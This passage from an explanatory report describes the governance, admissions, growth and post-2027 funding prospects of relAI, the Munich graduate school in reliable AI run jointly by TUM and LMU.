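The committee covered the school's main research areas and gave each university two seats. With the directors, that makes three people from each university. Neither LMU nor the DAAD explained in these accounts who would break a tie, how long members serve or whether the directors vote. The full proposal had to describe how the school would govern itself, so the applicants presumably settled these questions in early 2022.

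All six are professors at the two universities. None came from the Fraunhofer institutes, Helmholtz Munich or the partner companies, although the DAAD had pressed applicants to involve industry in the schools. Partners may have a say through the Fellow Assembly or another board, but judging by the people named in 2022, the universities seem to have kept control of running the school.

Nil Ayday, a doctoral candidate who joined relAI as a master's student in the first cohort, is one of its student representatives. Lüber (2026), in *Deep tech needs deep thinking*, reports that she came to Munich from Turkey and found it easy to decide to stay for a doctorate. She values the school's network most because it connects her with people in other research groups and disciplines. The DAAD mentions her role in its presentation of the schools but does not say whether student representatives have a vote.

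A coordination office does the daily work. It belongs to the Munich Data Science Institute (MDSI) and is on TUM's campus in Garching, north of Munich. The best description of its work is the MDSI's *Coordinator of the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, a job notice with a deadline of 14 June 2026. The coordinator organises career fairs, retreats and training courses, plans recruitment, and is the main contact for fellows and partners. The coordinator also monitors the budget with TUM's central administration and reports to the directors and the DAAD. The job pays up to grade E13, which is also the grade for the school's doctoral candidates.

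In October 2022, one of the school's three science managers worked for LMU and two for TUM. A staff list for Kutyniok's chair at LMU includes a programme manager for relAI, and the school's LMU address is the same as the chair's. Each director therefore has part of the administration nearby, but the larger part is in an institute that Günnemann also heads. This probably gives him more influence over everyday matters than the directors' equal titles suggest.

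### Joint direction, one grant holder

The DAAD's announcement of the winners, carried by the news service idw, named TUM as the selected university and listed LMU under "also participating", along with the Fraunhofer institutes and Helmholtz Munich. LMU nevertheless supplies half of the school's leadership. According to a page by one of TUM's chairs, the two universities control the school jointly, and on the TUM side it sits under the MDSI.

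The two descriptions are consistent if academic decisions and financial responsibility are separate. For example, the school selects a doctoral candidate supervised by an LMU professor, and LMU employs and enrols the candidate. TUM receives the money from the DAAD and passes LMU its share. TUM's administration and the coordinator then account for that money, including what LMU has spent.

This gives TUM more formal power, because it answers to the DAAD if something goes wrong and can hardly let a partner spend money on things the grant does not allow. LMU also has leverage, because TUM could not deliver the school it promised in the application without LMU's professors and degree programmes. The arrangement probably works because the two universities need each other and because most disagreements about a graduate school concern courses and candidates rather than which costs the grant covers.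 The cooperation agreement that applicants had to submit would show what happens in harder cases, such as a budget cut, but the universities do not include it in what they publish about the school.

### How students get in

relAI chooses its own students. The DAAD pays for the places, but applicants apply directly to the school. There are three main ways in:

| Route | Main requirements | Who pays |
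|---|---|---|
| Master's scholarship | Excellent bachelor's degree; a place on a related master's course at TUM or LMU | relAI |
| Doctoral post | Excellent master's degree; a relAI fellow as host | relAI |
| Associated doctoral candidate | A relevant research topic; a relAI fellow among the supervisors; outside funding | The supervisor's project funds, with travel grants from relAI |

For the funded places, the degree can be in computer science, mathematics, engineering, the natural sciences or another subject related to data science or AI. Applicants must also be interested in working on reliable AI. Under the formal rules, a mathematician who has never studied machine learning can therefore apply.

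The university decides on master's applicants' degree places and relAI decides on their scholarships, so relAI cannot take someone the university has rejected. According to the DAAD's profile, applicants must already have a place on a master's course. But according to the school's own text, as reproduced by Afroscientric, people can apply for the place and the scholarship at the same time, and relAI makes its offers subject to university admission.

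According to EthioScholarship's listings page *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence relAI Scholarship 2027 in Germany (Funded)*, relAI's deadline in 2026 was 15 June, but most of the relevant master's courses closed at the end of May. Anyone who found relAI in early June had probably missed the deadline for the degree that the scholarship requires.

Doctoral applicants go through a winter round. relAI published this timetable for 2025/26 on its application platform, which LMU hosts:

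| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Applications due | 13 January 2026 |
| References due | 20 January 2026 |
| Screening | January and February |
| Interviews | February |
| Decision | March |
| Start | 1 April 2026, or later in the year |

A candidate from India or Brazil who receives an offer in March can hardly get a visa and move to Munich by 1 April, so the option to start later is very important for a programme that wants half its students from abroad. According to EuroTech Universities, the first call for doctoral candidates after the launch had a similar deadline, 9 January 2023.

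Master's and doctoral students follow a curriculum with four parts: lectures and seminars, internships and stays abroad, courses in soft skills and science communication, and a thesis. Doctoral candidates can skip the lectures. Each master's student works with one fellow and a doctoral candidate. Each doctoral candidate has a team of supervisors, which according to Günnemann includes experts in methods and in an application. Someone working on medical images, for instance, might have a machine-learning researcher and a medical researcher as supervisors.

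Associated doctoral candidates follow the same curriculum in addition to a post they already have through a supervisor's research grant. The school pays for their travel and training but not their salaries, so it can grow cheaply this way. The DAAD's heading for this route also includes associated master's students, but its description covers only doctoral candidates.

### From 28 students to more than 100

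The Bavarian science minister, Markus Blume, formally opened relAI on 26 July 2023, a year after its federal funding began and nine months after the first students arrived. Blume presented the school as part of Bavaria's own AI policy and its €5.5 billion Hightech Agenda, although the grant comes from the federal government. At the opening, Kutyniok said the school had eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates, and could offer 15 master's places and 10 doctoral posts a year.

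These numbers don't quite match other accounts. Ayday remembers a first cohort of twelve "from all over the world". She may have been counting doctoral candidates as well, or a few master's students may have left by the following summer. The 20 doctoral candidates are twice the number of posts per year. The extra candidates could be from the round with the January 2023 deadline, if they had already started by July, or they could be associated candidates.

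Three years later the school is much larger. The Munich Data Science Institute wrote in its job notice that more than 100 master's students and doctoral researchers take part at the same time, supervised by more than 50 professors. The first figure almost certainly includes associated candidates, though the institute did not say so. At the yearly intake that Kutyniok gave, a full school has 60 funded places. The hypothetical school in the budget example also had 60, and it had only about €195,000 a year left for everything else. Another 40 students would cost about €476,000 a year, even if all were master's students on full scholarships, the cheapest kind of place.

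So unless relAI has changed the mix of places or found other money, at least 40 of its 100 members probably draw no salary or scholarship from the grant. The DAAD's rules let a school include as many unfunded students as funded ones. The total of 100 is a fair measure of how many people the school trains, but it probably overstates how many the federal government pays for.

The number of supervisors has grown more slowly. The DAAD's undated profile lists 33 academic fellows, compared with more than 50 professors in 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same group. relAI also has associated fellows, such as Tobias Lasser of TUM (*Tobias Lasser is now an associated fellow of relAI*, TUM, 2024). The DAAD's call introduced this status for colleagues from abroad, so relAI seems to use it more broadly.

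Some of the growth is recent. According to *Latest Updates* (2026), LMU's newsletter on AI at the university, Björn Eskofier, who works on AI support for therapy decisions, and Valentin Hofmann, who studies robust and fair language models, joined as fellows in spring 2026. The May issue also lists Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, and Carsten Marr, who develops interpretable models for examining blood cells, as new fellows. Hofmann and Plank work on language, which had no field of its own when the school started. Plank's work falls under algorithmic decision-making.

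The newest field, learning and instruction, also gives the school a reason to recruit fellows from education research, who did not clearly fit the original plan.

### After 2027

The federal grant and the coordinator's contract in the job notice both end on 31 December 2027. TUM envisages extending the contract if the project funding continues. The coordinator's duties include "coordination of the application for project continuation after 2027", so the school evidently intends to continue and to apply for more funding, though the notice does not name the funder.

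Neither the DAAD nor the BMFTR appears to have announced a second funding period or a successor programme by early December 2026. The DAAD now says that the schools contribute to the federal government's High-Tech Agenda, which ties them to the current government's plans as well as to the AI strategy of 2018. The programme's evaluation also covers whether the model can last. These are favourable signs, but they don't guarantee further funding. In 2021 the DAAD asked applicants how they would keep their schools going after federal funding ended, which suggests that it did not plan to fund them indefinitely.

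The uncertainty already affects people joining the school:

| Start of a full-length place | Months within the grant period | Months after it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral post, April 2026 | 21 | 15 |
| Master's scholarship, October 2026 | 15 | 9 |
| Doctoral post, April 2027 | 9 | 27 |

EthioScholarship expected the next doctoral call to open in December 2026. If that round follows the last one's timetable, new candidates could start in April 2027, and three-quarters of a three-year post would still need funding when the grant runs out. TUM and LMU could cover the rest themselves, ask supervisors to pay from their research grants or offer shorter contracts at first. Applicants may want to ask which of these applies before accepting a post.

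If the grant ended, students could still earn their degrees, because they enrol at TUM or LMU, which award the qualifications. The professors would also keep their jobs, but the scholarships, the doctoral posts and most of the office are at risk. If no large funder steps in, the easiest part to save would be the associated route, where salaries already come from elsewhere and relAI needs money only for travel, courses and a small staff. With only that route, the school could still train doctoral candidates in reliable AI, but it would have much less to offer a student who could take a funded place abroad. Bavaria might also provide money, since its science minister welcomed the school warmly in 2023, though he promised no funding in his published remarks.
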